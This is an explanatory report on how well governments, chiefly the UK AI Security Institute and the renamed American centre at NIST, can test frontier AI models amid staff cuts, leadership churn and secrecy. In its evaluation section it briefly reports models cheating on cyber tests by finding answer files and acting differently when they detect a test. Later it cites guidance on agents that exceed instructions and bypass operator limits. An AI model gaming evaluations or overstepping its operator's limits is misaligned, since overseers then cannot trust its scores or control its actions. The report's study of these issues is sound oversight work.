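# What happens to AI oversight when government measurement capacity shrinks

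## What does a government have to be able to measure to oversee AI?

Measurement capacity is a government's ability to find out for itself, reliably and in time, what a technology does and what effects it has. In artificial intelligence (AI), the hardest things to measure are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies build them. A government that wants to regulate a frontier model, buy it, or warn hospitals about it needs to know how well it writes software, answers biology questions, or finds weak points in a computer network. Officials can test the model themselves or rely on what the developer tells them.

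Political scientists call a government's general ability to gather information its information capacity. *The Lay of the Land*, by Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, traces it across countries using three indicators: a reliable census, a permanent statistical agency and the regular release of yearbooks. For AI, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) distinguishes measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement to detect changes. In its example, face recognition, academics audited a handful of commercial systems once, in 2018, and found that performance varied with gender and skin type. The next year NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested more than a hundred. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results continuously, but only for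 products that any customer could buy. Governments have since gone further and asked for pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it.

Three kinds of public body do this measuring. AI safety institutes test advanced models and develop methods for testing them. Britain has the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its American counterpart is part of NIST and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name. Product regulators deal with AI that is built into products such as scanners, cars and aircraft, and they have long experience of how such products fail. Statistical offices survey firms and households to learn who uses AI and what happens to jobs and wages, but they do not test AI itself. When they cannot collect a figure, such as a price, they may impute it, which means estimating it from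 other observations. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) likewise treated monitoring as work for both central government and individual regulators.

### The parts of measurement capacity

*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) divides technical AI governance into the tasks of assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring. To carry out these tasks, an agency needs skilled people, access to models and company records, computing power and test environments, validated methods, unbroken data series, legal power to demand information, and freedom to publish.

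A government needs technical staff first, because the other parts can't be used without them. In June 2023 the British science ministry had one AI researcher. Less than a year later, the chair of the new AI Security Institute counted more than thirty technical researchers in the institute's progress report, and the institute now reports over 100 technical staff.

Government testers need more than the ability to use a model. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), agreements with developers gave the American centre, then called CAISI, access to models before and after release, confidential exchange of results, and a waiver of the terms of service so that testers could try to break a model's safeguards. Testers also need company records, especially the results of the developer's own tests.

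Both institutes get this access by consent. CAISSI's mandate is to establish voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. By May 2026, it had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that UK AISI has no legislative basis, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026) attributes its access to the trust it has built with developers. Trust has worked so far, but it gives officials no remedy against a company that refuses or one they have never heard of. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, because a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any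 official knew it existed.

Evaluation methods are the least mature part of measurement capacity. Consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", according to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026). A validated method produces scores that track how a model behaves in real use, but that link can weaken over time. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how developers learn what evaluators look for, until a model does well on the test without becoming safer or more reliable outside it.

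A government needs repeated measurements to see how quickly AI is improving. The AI Security Institute found that frontier models succeeded on fewer than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and on more than 40% in 2025. The 2025 figure alone would not have shown how quickly they improved. CAISI could estimate in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was about eight months behind the frontier because it had scores for earlier American models to compare it with. An agency that skips a year may be unable to collect the missing data later if the developer has withdrawn the models.

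Freedom to publish belongs on this list, even though a government can know something without publishing it. Publishing methods lets outsiders find mistakes in them, and publishing results lets regulators and hospitals act on them.

### One evaluation from request to publication

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. To show how the parts of an evaluation depend on each other, this section follows one example, a pre-deployment test of whether a new model can break into computer networks. The order below comes mainly from the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) and from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union.

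The institute first asks the developer for a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, and conversations with the engineers who know the model best. If it gets only the public version, it cannot tell from the results whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it. The developer will want assurance that an unreleased product will not leak. UK AISI uses code names for companies and testing exercises, and gives each group of staff only the information it needs. Many requests end in a compromise. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often receive limited access, limited information and little time, which makes their results less rigorous.

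Most of the thinking has to happen before the model arrives. Staff decide what to measure and why a given set of tasks would measure it, and they establish baselines, such as how human experts or earlier models do on the same tasks. UK AISI also drafts the report in advance, including the kind of headline claims it expects to make, a practice known as preregistration. An institute without network security specialists will probably use a public benchmark instead. The benchmark may be so easy that every strong model gets full marks, or its answers may have been in the model's training data.

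The next step is elicitation, which means adjusting the model's instructions, tools and settings to find out how much it can do. Evaluators who put in too little effort will underestimate the model, but they can also overestimate it by tuning too much on the tasks used for the final score. The international network therefore advises splitting the tasks into three sets that don't overlap: two to five tasks for free experimentation, about 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. These proportions are a rule of thumb, and the network says the absolute number of tasks matters more.

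The full run needs computing power and a safe copy of a network for the model to attack. The damage from a shortage of computing power is easy to miss because the test still produces a number. For *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, the AI Security Institute tested the same models with increasingly large budgets of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeeded four times out of five on cyber tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeeded as often on tasks that take about fourteen hours. One simulated attack would take an expert roughly twenty hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. An agency that could afford only the small budget would have reported the two-hour figure in good faith. More computing power does not always improve results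 (on a health benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget), but finding that out requires paying for the larger runs.

After a test, people have to read what the model did. UK AISI staff reviewed 6,390 test transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found refusals and faulty tools, either of which can lower a model's score and make it look less capable than it is. Cheating can make a model look more capable, for example when it finds the answer file instead of breaking into a system. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Some models also behave differently when something in the task hints at a test. Software can scan transcripts for all these problems, but the international network wants evaluators to check the scanner against human judgement on a sample, so governments still need some skilled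 readers, though fewer.

The remaining steps are to put error margins on the score, compare it with the baselines and the older series, tell the developer, and publish. The American centre, then called US AISI, and its British partner produced a report on OpenAI's o1 model (US AISI, 2024). It covered the design of the test agent, cost, uncertainty and transcript review, which is enough detail for an outsider to challenge the results. Much testing is never reported so fully. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, the British institute had evaluated 22 models, which it did not name, and published two detailed evaluations.

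Extra capacity at one step does little to make up for a shortage at another. Even a hundred engineers cannot test a model they cannot access, and without engineers, nobody in government can interpret the model's test score.

### Capacity against workload

A staff count alone cannot show whether an agency has enough capacity. A better measure is the testing hours available divided by the total hours needed, which is the number of models times the hours each one needs. For example, a hypothetical team with 12,000 hours a year can do all the work for twelve models that need 1,000 hours each. If twenty-four models come out the next year, the same team can do half the work. If each model also needs twice the hours, the team can do a quarter of the work, even though it has lost no staff.

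A government has many models to test. For the period from spring to the end of September 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists published tests of six models from five developers: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model also takes more work to test as models improve. The institute estimates that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work, so finding the limit of a better model takes more tokens. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who set up CAISI at NIST and now heads an AI company, calls the widening gap between what AI can do and what anyone can check "verification asymmetry".

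Better tools could let each tester do more. UK AISI has released one program that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, and another that helps evaluators follow an agent's work. If such tools doubled each tester's output, half the staff could do the same work, but the actual gain would have to be measured.

### Cuts, priorities, secrecy and pressure

Loss of capacity is only one of several reasons an agency may say nothing in public about a dangerous model.

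- **Cut:** Six of the ten lose their jobs, and the biology tests stop because none of the remaining four can run them.
- **Changed priorities:** All ten stay, but a minister moves them from testing for discrimination to testing foreign models.
- **Secrecy:** All ten finish the test and find a serious weakness, and the government classifies the report.
- **Political pressure:** The ten write that the model is unsafe, and an official strikes the sentence out before publication.

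Rehiring would help in the first case and do nothing in the others. Real events are harder to classify. The British institute changed its name from "safety" to "security" in February 2025 and narrowed its scope. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes this as a political rather than technical decision. The institute's technical staff has more than tripled since 2024, so its priorities changed without a cut. The American centre's case involves several kinds of change at once. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported an order to pause public reports, which concerns secrecy. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead to altered findings, while others expect it to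 bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and that does affect its capacity.

A government that stops running its tests for two years because priorities have changed can lose the ability to run them. The tests go out of date, and the people who knew how to run them find other work.

### Two starting positions

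Some argue that staff cuts leave the government less able to assess AI because it already has too few specialists. Frazier (2025) made this case in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, when the Trump administration was planning to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST. Probationary employees are federal workers who were recently hired or moved to a new post, which makes them easier to dismiss. Frazier attributed the shortage to the far higher pay at private laboratories. A recruitment drive that aimed for more than 500 people had brought in 250 by October 2024, and people who watch colleagues lose their jobs are less likely to apply. In Fortune (2025), Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned that the cuts would severely damage the government's ability to research AI safety.

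The opposing argument is that agencies take on functions under successive governments and seldom give any up, so part of the payroll may serve purposes that nobody would choose today. A narrow mandate needs fewer people, and CAISI's national-security evaluations now concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. UK AISI published results on leading models when it had about thirty researchers. Its 2024 scheme used automated tests, which took one to two weeks including the report, to decide which models experts should study for several more weeks. Even Whittlestone and Clark, who wanted governments to build this capacity, expected them to contract out some of the work.

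Frazier expected supporters of the layoffs to argue that removing risk-averse staff would speed up AI progress. He replied that NIST carries out policies that others set. The supporters' argument is about priorities, and it leaves open whether a smaller staff can do the core work.

The effect of staff cuts depends heavily on who leaves. Closing an outdated programme and dismissing the employees with the least job protection can have very different results, even when the cuts are the same size. Probationary employees have less protection because they took up their posts recently, and in a field as new as AI testing, they may well be the specialists.

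If cuts do weaken the government's ability to measure AI, three effects should follow. Agencies would lose expertise that the remaining staff cannot replace from written instructions. Officials would come to depend on companies' data and tests in place of their own; Whittlestone and Clark predicted in 2021 that private interests would fill such a gap with measurements that suit themselves. The bodies responsible for finding problems would also take longer to discover them. If the agencies had staff to spare, a cut should cause none of these effects, or only a brief disruption while the remaining staff reorganize the work.

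## What has happened to the government bodies that test frontier AI?

Since February 2025, the American centre has faced planned dismissals, changed its name twice, lost several directors and reportedly been told to stop publishing some of its findings. Its British counterpart grew over the same period. However, many of the changes in Washington were not cuts, and some reports of the American centre's decline conflict with the dates of its own publications.

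### The American centre from 2023 to May 2026

The United States and Britain both set up AI safety institutes in late 2023. The American institute began inside NIST with the cooperation of most large developers. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta among the companies that signed up to help, while Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla stayed out. By the end of 2024 the institute had tested unreleased models with its British partner. Congress had never established it in law, though members have since introduced bills to do so.

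The institute remained in place after Donald Trump took office in January 2025 and rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, left at the start of the year, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February that she was leaving. Neither body had a permanent head on 19 February, when news broke that the administration planned to dismiss up to 500 probationary employees at NIST.

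The plan covered roughly one in seven of NIST's approximately 3,400 employees. The institute stood to lose a much larger share because it was so new that most of its staff were still on probation, which typically lasts a year in American agencies. Meyer concluded that the institute was "effectively done for", but it went on testing models under a new name. It is still unclear how many of the institute's staff NIST dismissed, because the figures NIST officials have given cover the whole agency or its laboratories and don't separate out the institute.

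In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At his confirmation hearing he had praised NIST's AI expertise and said he wanted a "light-touch" approach built on standards. Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) describes the new name as a shift of emphasis away from safety. Under the president's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the centre was to collaborate with leading American developers, and its assessments shifted to their Chinese competitors. In September, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Two months later the centre tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also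 agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate AI before agencies purchase it.

The centre's access to unreleased models improved. In May 2026, fifteen months after the planned dismissals, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. One of the three had refused to join in 2024. The centre oversees the group that does the testing, which is drawn from several agencies.

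### Money and people

Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, and the centre still gets that sum each year, though its workload has grown. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

That story calls the centre "tiny" and mentions departures, but a reliable count of its staff is hard to find. Its budget gives a rough upper limit. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads (an assumption that is probably low for this labour market), $10 million pays for forty people and leaves nothing for computing power. Staff on loan from other agencies could raise the number somewhat.

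The figures for NIST as a whole are much firmer. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) cites Kevin Stine, who directs the agency's Information Technology Laboratory, as saying that NIST had shed more than 700 positions in about a year. That is a fifth of the workforce that Meyer described. The laboratory had lost about 89 people, almost a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left. Stine attributed the agency's losses to resignations and voluntary schemes, among other measures. The people who leave under voluntary schemes are likely to include those with good offers elsewhere.

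The administration's May 2025 budget proposal would have cut $325 million from NIST, but the spending package that became law in January 2026 cut $13 million from the agency's laboratory programme. Stine called these "relatively good numbers" compared with other proposals he had seen. NIST therefore lost staff much faster than funding, so it could, at least in principle, hire again.

The AI centre did not necessarily suffer the same losses. Stine said that the laboratory would concentrate on fewer activities and put emerging technologies and the administration's priorities first, which should have protected work on AI. But NIST also does AI work outside the centre. In November 2026 its cybersecurity programme issued a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. A week earlier the programme had issued *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports the findings of a meeting of more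 than 400 people on how to handle AI incidents. The laboratory also checks the encryption products that the government buys, and the queue for these checks is about six months. A loss of staff at the laboratory can weaken the oversight of AI even if nobody leaves the centre.

### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre. He was out within days, and reports differ on why. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which the Pentagon had by then labelled a risk. Mitchell's sources said in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) that Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department picked somebody else.

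It is reasonable to hesitate over such an appointment, because the director would be judging a former employer and its rivals. But the same objection would rule out a large share of the people who have built or tested a frontier model, so a government that applied it strictly would have to find its experts elsewhere or train them.

The department chose Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent three years as a vice-president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) gives the same explanation and reports that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, also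 became acting head of the centre, and he still held both posts on 8 November.

The department expected its search for a director to end in weeks, but it was still open in November. That delay is harder to explain as planned than the interim director's departure after three months, which is unremarkable. The vacancy matters more at this centre than it would at a regulator with legal powers, because somebody has to maintain the centre's voluntary agreements with developers, settle disputes over what testers may see, and argue for the budget. Raman can do this, but he also has to run the rest of NIST.

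### Executive Order 14409 and the reported instruction

On 2 June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Stanciuc describes it as a slimmed-down order that asks developers to submit new models for review but does not require them to. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the order directs the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The same officials decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when it is appropriate to share an assessment with developers and researchers.

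The last provision keeps results from the public, and even the developer may not learn what the government found in the developer's model unless the NSA's director thinks it should. However, the process that Budd quotes covers only cyber capabilities, not the biological and chemical risks that the centre also tests for.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, notes that the newspaper relied on several people familiar with the matter. The text of the instruction is not public, so its exact scope is unclear.

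There are serious arguments for secrecy. If a public report showed that one model was much better than the rest at breaking into networks, hostile states would learn which model is worth stealing, and criminals would learn which one to try. Publishing detailed descriptions of the tests also helps developers train for them. The NSA knows of weaknesses in real systems that it could never show a civilian agency, let alone publish, and a model's ability to find those weaknesses is among the most useful things a government could measure. Companies may also reveal more to testers who are certain not to publish.

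Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, accepted much of this in his letter of 26 June to two White House officials. He praised the NSA's expertise and named the theft of American technology and attacks on AI systems by foreign states as real dangers. But he argued that publishing nothing also does harm, because researchers and companies build on the centre's published work and its reports on Chinese models had given American businesses a reason to avoid unsafe products. He asked the administration to let the centre work alongside the security agencies and publish "to the extent possible".

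Budd's position is easier to defend than full secrecy or full disclosure because it allows different rules for different kinds of information. An attack technique that still works ought to stay secret. A model's pass or fail result on a type of test usually helps an attacker much less, and a hospital or a bank can act on it.

The administration has also been secretive about its procedures. In August it finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. In *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, Tucker (2026) expected this process to influence how companies develop and use AI. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework. By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Hale (2026) reports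 in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the group fears officials could use the framework to conceal manipulation and corruption.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but around the start of November the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote to the group and declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The security argument for withholding a testing framework is weaker than the one for withholding test results. A framework would presumably settle who tests which models and when, and outsiders need to know that much to judge whether the government is testing at all. Officials could remove any parts that might reveal methods.

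### What stopped and what went on

NIST's publications list contradicts the Associated Press report of 8 November 2026 that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The dates are listed below, with the two press reports in italics.

| Date | Publication or event | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Joint test with UK AISI | OpenAI's o1 |
| September 2025 | Assessment | DeepSeek models (Chinese) |
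| November 2025 (date of testing) | Assessment | Kimi K2 Thinking (Chinese) |
| Early 2026 | Draft guidance | Automated benchmark tests |
| 1 May 2026 | Assessment | DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese) |
| 9 June 2026 | *Report of the instruction to stop publishing* | Leading models |
| 17 July 2026 | Assessment | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) |
| Mid-August to mid-October 2026 | Assessment | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) |
| 16 October 2026 | Guidance, with the NSA and CISA | AI agents that exceed their instructions |
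| 8 November 2026 | *Report that the centre has stopped publishing* | Its research in general |
| 24 November 2026 | Draft guidance | How much AI helps people do dangerous or difficult tasks |

The centre published at least two assessments and one set of guidance between the reported instruction and the Associated Press story. NIST also lists a joint exercise with the British institute in those months. The news agency's phrasing was therefore too broad. A narrower statement later in the story fits the record better. It says Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped releasing reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing.

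CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) runs to 21 pages. The centre finished it on 8 July, three weeks after the Chinese company Z.ai released the model, and NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the report's release date as 17 July. The testers found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. China's best downloadable model was thus roughly six months behind the American frontier overall and four months behind on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 would help a user develop software that exploits a security hole, and it refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did. It also resisted hijacking attempts better than other downloadable Chinese models.

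The centre had to publish scores for American models to make those comparisons. So even in July there was no complete ban on publishing their capabilities, at least for models already on the market. The instruction may never have covered such comparisons, officials may have made an exception for them, or officials may have relaxed the instruction after Budd's letter, which had singled out the reports on Chinese models for praise. The dates fit all three explanations.

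There has been no full public assessment of a leading American model since the centre was renamed in June 2025. The table shows that this gap began a year before the June 2026 instruction, which reports about the instruction tend to leave out. During that year, all the centre's assessments of named models were of Chinese models. The public testing of unreleased American models dates from before the renaming, when the centre was the US AI Safety Institute. The instruction probably mainly affected reports that had not yet been written, especially any that might have followed from the May 2026 agreements.

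Chinese models are also easier to report on. Z.ai and DeepSeek let anyone download their models, so the centre can test them without an agreement and has no developer's secrets to protect. A critical report on Chinese models suits the administration's policy too.

Guidance continued because it reveals no findings about any model. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) gives companies ten voluntary practices for cases in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take and bypasses the limits its operator set. The last two are to notify the government and to share information with the public. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, November 2026), a draft open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers how much access to AI changes what a person can do. Such work needs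 people who know how to run evaluations, so the centre evidently still has some, but the guidance does not show how many models they can test or how well.

### Closer to the White House

The centre took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn of 2026. This renaming is weaker evidence of a change in purpose than the one in June 2025, because the whole executive branch was changing its vocabulary. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes an order to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" across all executive branch operations.

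A change in who directs the centre's staff could matter far more. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Budd had addressed his letter to these two men, and Lutnick had reportedly invited them as early as April to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The informal reporting line that the Associated Press described in November would be a looser arrangement. Neither account makes clear whether anyone has moved.

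The supporters have reason to expect more prominence and money. The centre has had no permanent director to speak for it, its budget is tiny for its task, and a finding that reaches the president's advisers directly can change a decision within days. In October the president also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy, so an office that stayed inside NIST risked being ignored. But supporters are still only hoping for the extra money.

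Critics fear that officials would soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts to carry out the policy. Neither side can yet point to a finding that the White House changed, but the arrangement makes such a change easier to carry out and harder to notice, particularly when the original results are secret. The move also has a practical drawback. Three senior people hold a sizeable part of the experience in an organisation of this size, and somebody else has to design the tests if they spend their days on coordination.

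### Britain, with eight times the money

UK AISI has about $80 million a year, based on the Associated Press's ratio. This pays for the more than 100 technical staff it reports, at salaries that are high for the British civil service. In 2025 it advertised technical specialist jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000. Frontier laboratories can pay far more, so the institute still relies partly on people who want to do public work.

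Its legal position is no stronger than the American centre's, but it differs in funding, staff, continuity and freedom to publish about American models.

The institute has used that freedom. Between spring and the end of September 2026, it published tests of six models, three of them American: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In those months, the American centre published assessments only of Chinese models.

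Money also affects what a test can find. The institute could afford to repeat its cyber tests with twenty times as many tokens, and found that the earlier tests had understated what the models could do.

Much of the cost of a cyber test comes before the run itself, because an agency needs earlier results to compare with and security specialists who can build a hard target. A small centre might be able to pay for a single run but lack the specialists or earlier results needed to do the test.

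The comparison shows that a civilian body in an allied country can publish test results on leading American models, which weakens the claim that national security requires complete silence about leading models. It doesn't settle how much governments should disclose, because British officials presumably withhold some details too. It also doesn't prove that the US government knows less than the British government, since the American centre or the NSA may have run similar tests on the same models and classified the results.

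### The European Union and Japan

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has grown since it opened in 2024, and the Commission has put its staff at more than 125. Many of them are lawyers and policy specialists, so the figure is not comparable with UK AISI's count of technical staff. The EU's AI Act lets the office demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and, since August 2026, impose fines. Neither the British nor the American body has these powers, but the office still needs enough skilled testers to use them.

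Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, also tested the Chinese model GLM-5.3, as the American centre had. It published its report on 30 October 2026 and found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack software, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026), a Japanese news report. The institute didn't need permission to test the model because Z.ai had released it for download. Its assessment would therefore have been available even if the American centre had kept its own secret. When only one or two governments may examine an unreleased model, institutes in other countries can't provide a substitute assessment.

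### Cuts, instability, secrecy and redirection

The clearest cuts were around the American centre. NIST lost a fifth of its staff, and its Information Technology Laboratory lost almost a quarter. There is less evidence of cuts at the centre itself. Some staff left, but nobody has documented how a dismissal plan affected it. Its budget has stayed level, but covers less of the work each year.

Instability is well documented in the departures of Burns and Fall and the long search for a successor. It can cause the same harm as a cut if experienced staff lose patience and leave, or if companies stop trusting that the people they deal with will stay. So far the companies' agreements appear to have held.

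The classified benchmarking, the reported instruction and the withheld framework documents are all forms of **secrecy**. A government can measure well in secret, and the NSA's involvement may even have improved what officials know about cyber risks, but outsiders cannot check. This makes it hard for them to judge the effect of staff losses, because a centre publishes nothing about a model whether it has stopped testing it or has tested it in secret.

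The shift towards Chinese models, federal purchasing and security risks is **redirection**. It began in 2025, before most of the secrecy, and the administration announced it openly. Transferring three senior officials to the White House would also be redirection. It would become political pressure if someone there began to change the findings, and it could become a loss of capacity if nobody replaced the officials.

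## What is lost when experienced technical staff leave?

How much NIST's staff losses matter depends on what the departing staff knew and whether they left it in a form others can use. Code, test sets and transcripts stay on an agency's servers, but tacit knowledge, the skill people hold and pass on through practice, mostly leaves with them.

### Skills that instructions leave out

The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists rely on tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, defines this as both knowledge that nobody has yet put into words or symbols and knowledge that perhaps nobody can. When an employee is about to leave an agency, a few weeks of writing can preserve the first kind, but passing on the second requires a successor to work alongside that employee.

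The best-known study of the subject, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), traced how seven British laboratories had learned to build a TEA laser, or were still trying. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced this powerful gas laser in early 1970. Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using only written sources, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one.

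Some of this was ordinary secrecy. Rival laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. But even open laboratories couldn't pass everything on, because they didn't know which details mattered. One group received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, and found this impossible. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

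Collins left open the possibility that someone could build the laser from written sources alone. One British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. Missing know-how delayed other laboratories and added to their expenses, but it did not permanently prevent them from building the laser.

A later case is closer to testing because it concerns a measurement. Russian physicists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, which expresses how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. Western laboratories did not repeat the result until the summer of 1999, some twenty years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of the delay to skills that had not been passed on to the Western teams. People who build a laser can see whether it works, but a laboratory that gets a poor value for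 a crystal has to work out whether the crystal or its own technique is to blame. An AI evaluator who gets a low score likewise has to work out whether the cause is the model or the evaluator's own technique.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and a later generation would have to repeat something like the original invention. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make it. However, much of the Soviet effort went into producing plutonium in a country that the war had wrecked, which weakens the comparison.

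Mackenzie and Spinardi's interviews with American weapons designers bear more directly on AI testing. The weapons laboratories had put much of their knowledge into programs of up to a million lines that simulate explosions. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* reports that the designers still insisted the programs did not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States, and their number was falling.

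In the Nth Country Experiment, however, the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified material. They produced a design, as the title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* indicates, though they did not have to build it. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. Capable newcomers can apparently get a long way from the literature, but they lack the practical skill to make a refined version work.

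The argument applies only partly to AI testing. Evaluations run in software, so one agency can give another an exact copy of a test, which nobody could do with a TEA laser. A transcript also records each step the model took. AI evaluators can therefore write down more of what they know than the laser's builders could. But the laser stayed much the same as people learned to build it, while AI developers release new models every few months. Instructions for testing last year's model may be wrong for this year's, and someone has to notice when they are.

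### What an AI evaluator knows

An agency can write down much of what it knows about elicitation, including its prompts, tools, token budgets and how it divides tasks between tuning and scoring. It is harder to record a tester's sense of which adjustment to try when a new model stalls halfway through a task, or when to stop trying. Much of today's written advice also began as someone's hunch. Before the British institute reran its cyber tests with more tokens, a tester had to wonder whether the token budget was the problem and ask for the money to find out.

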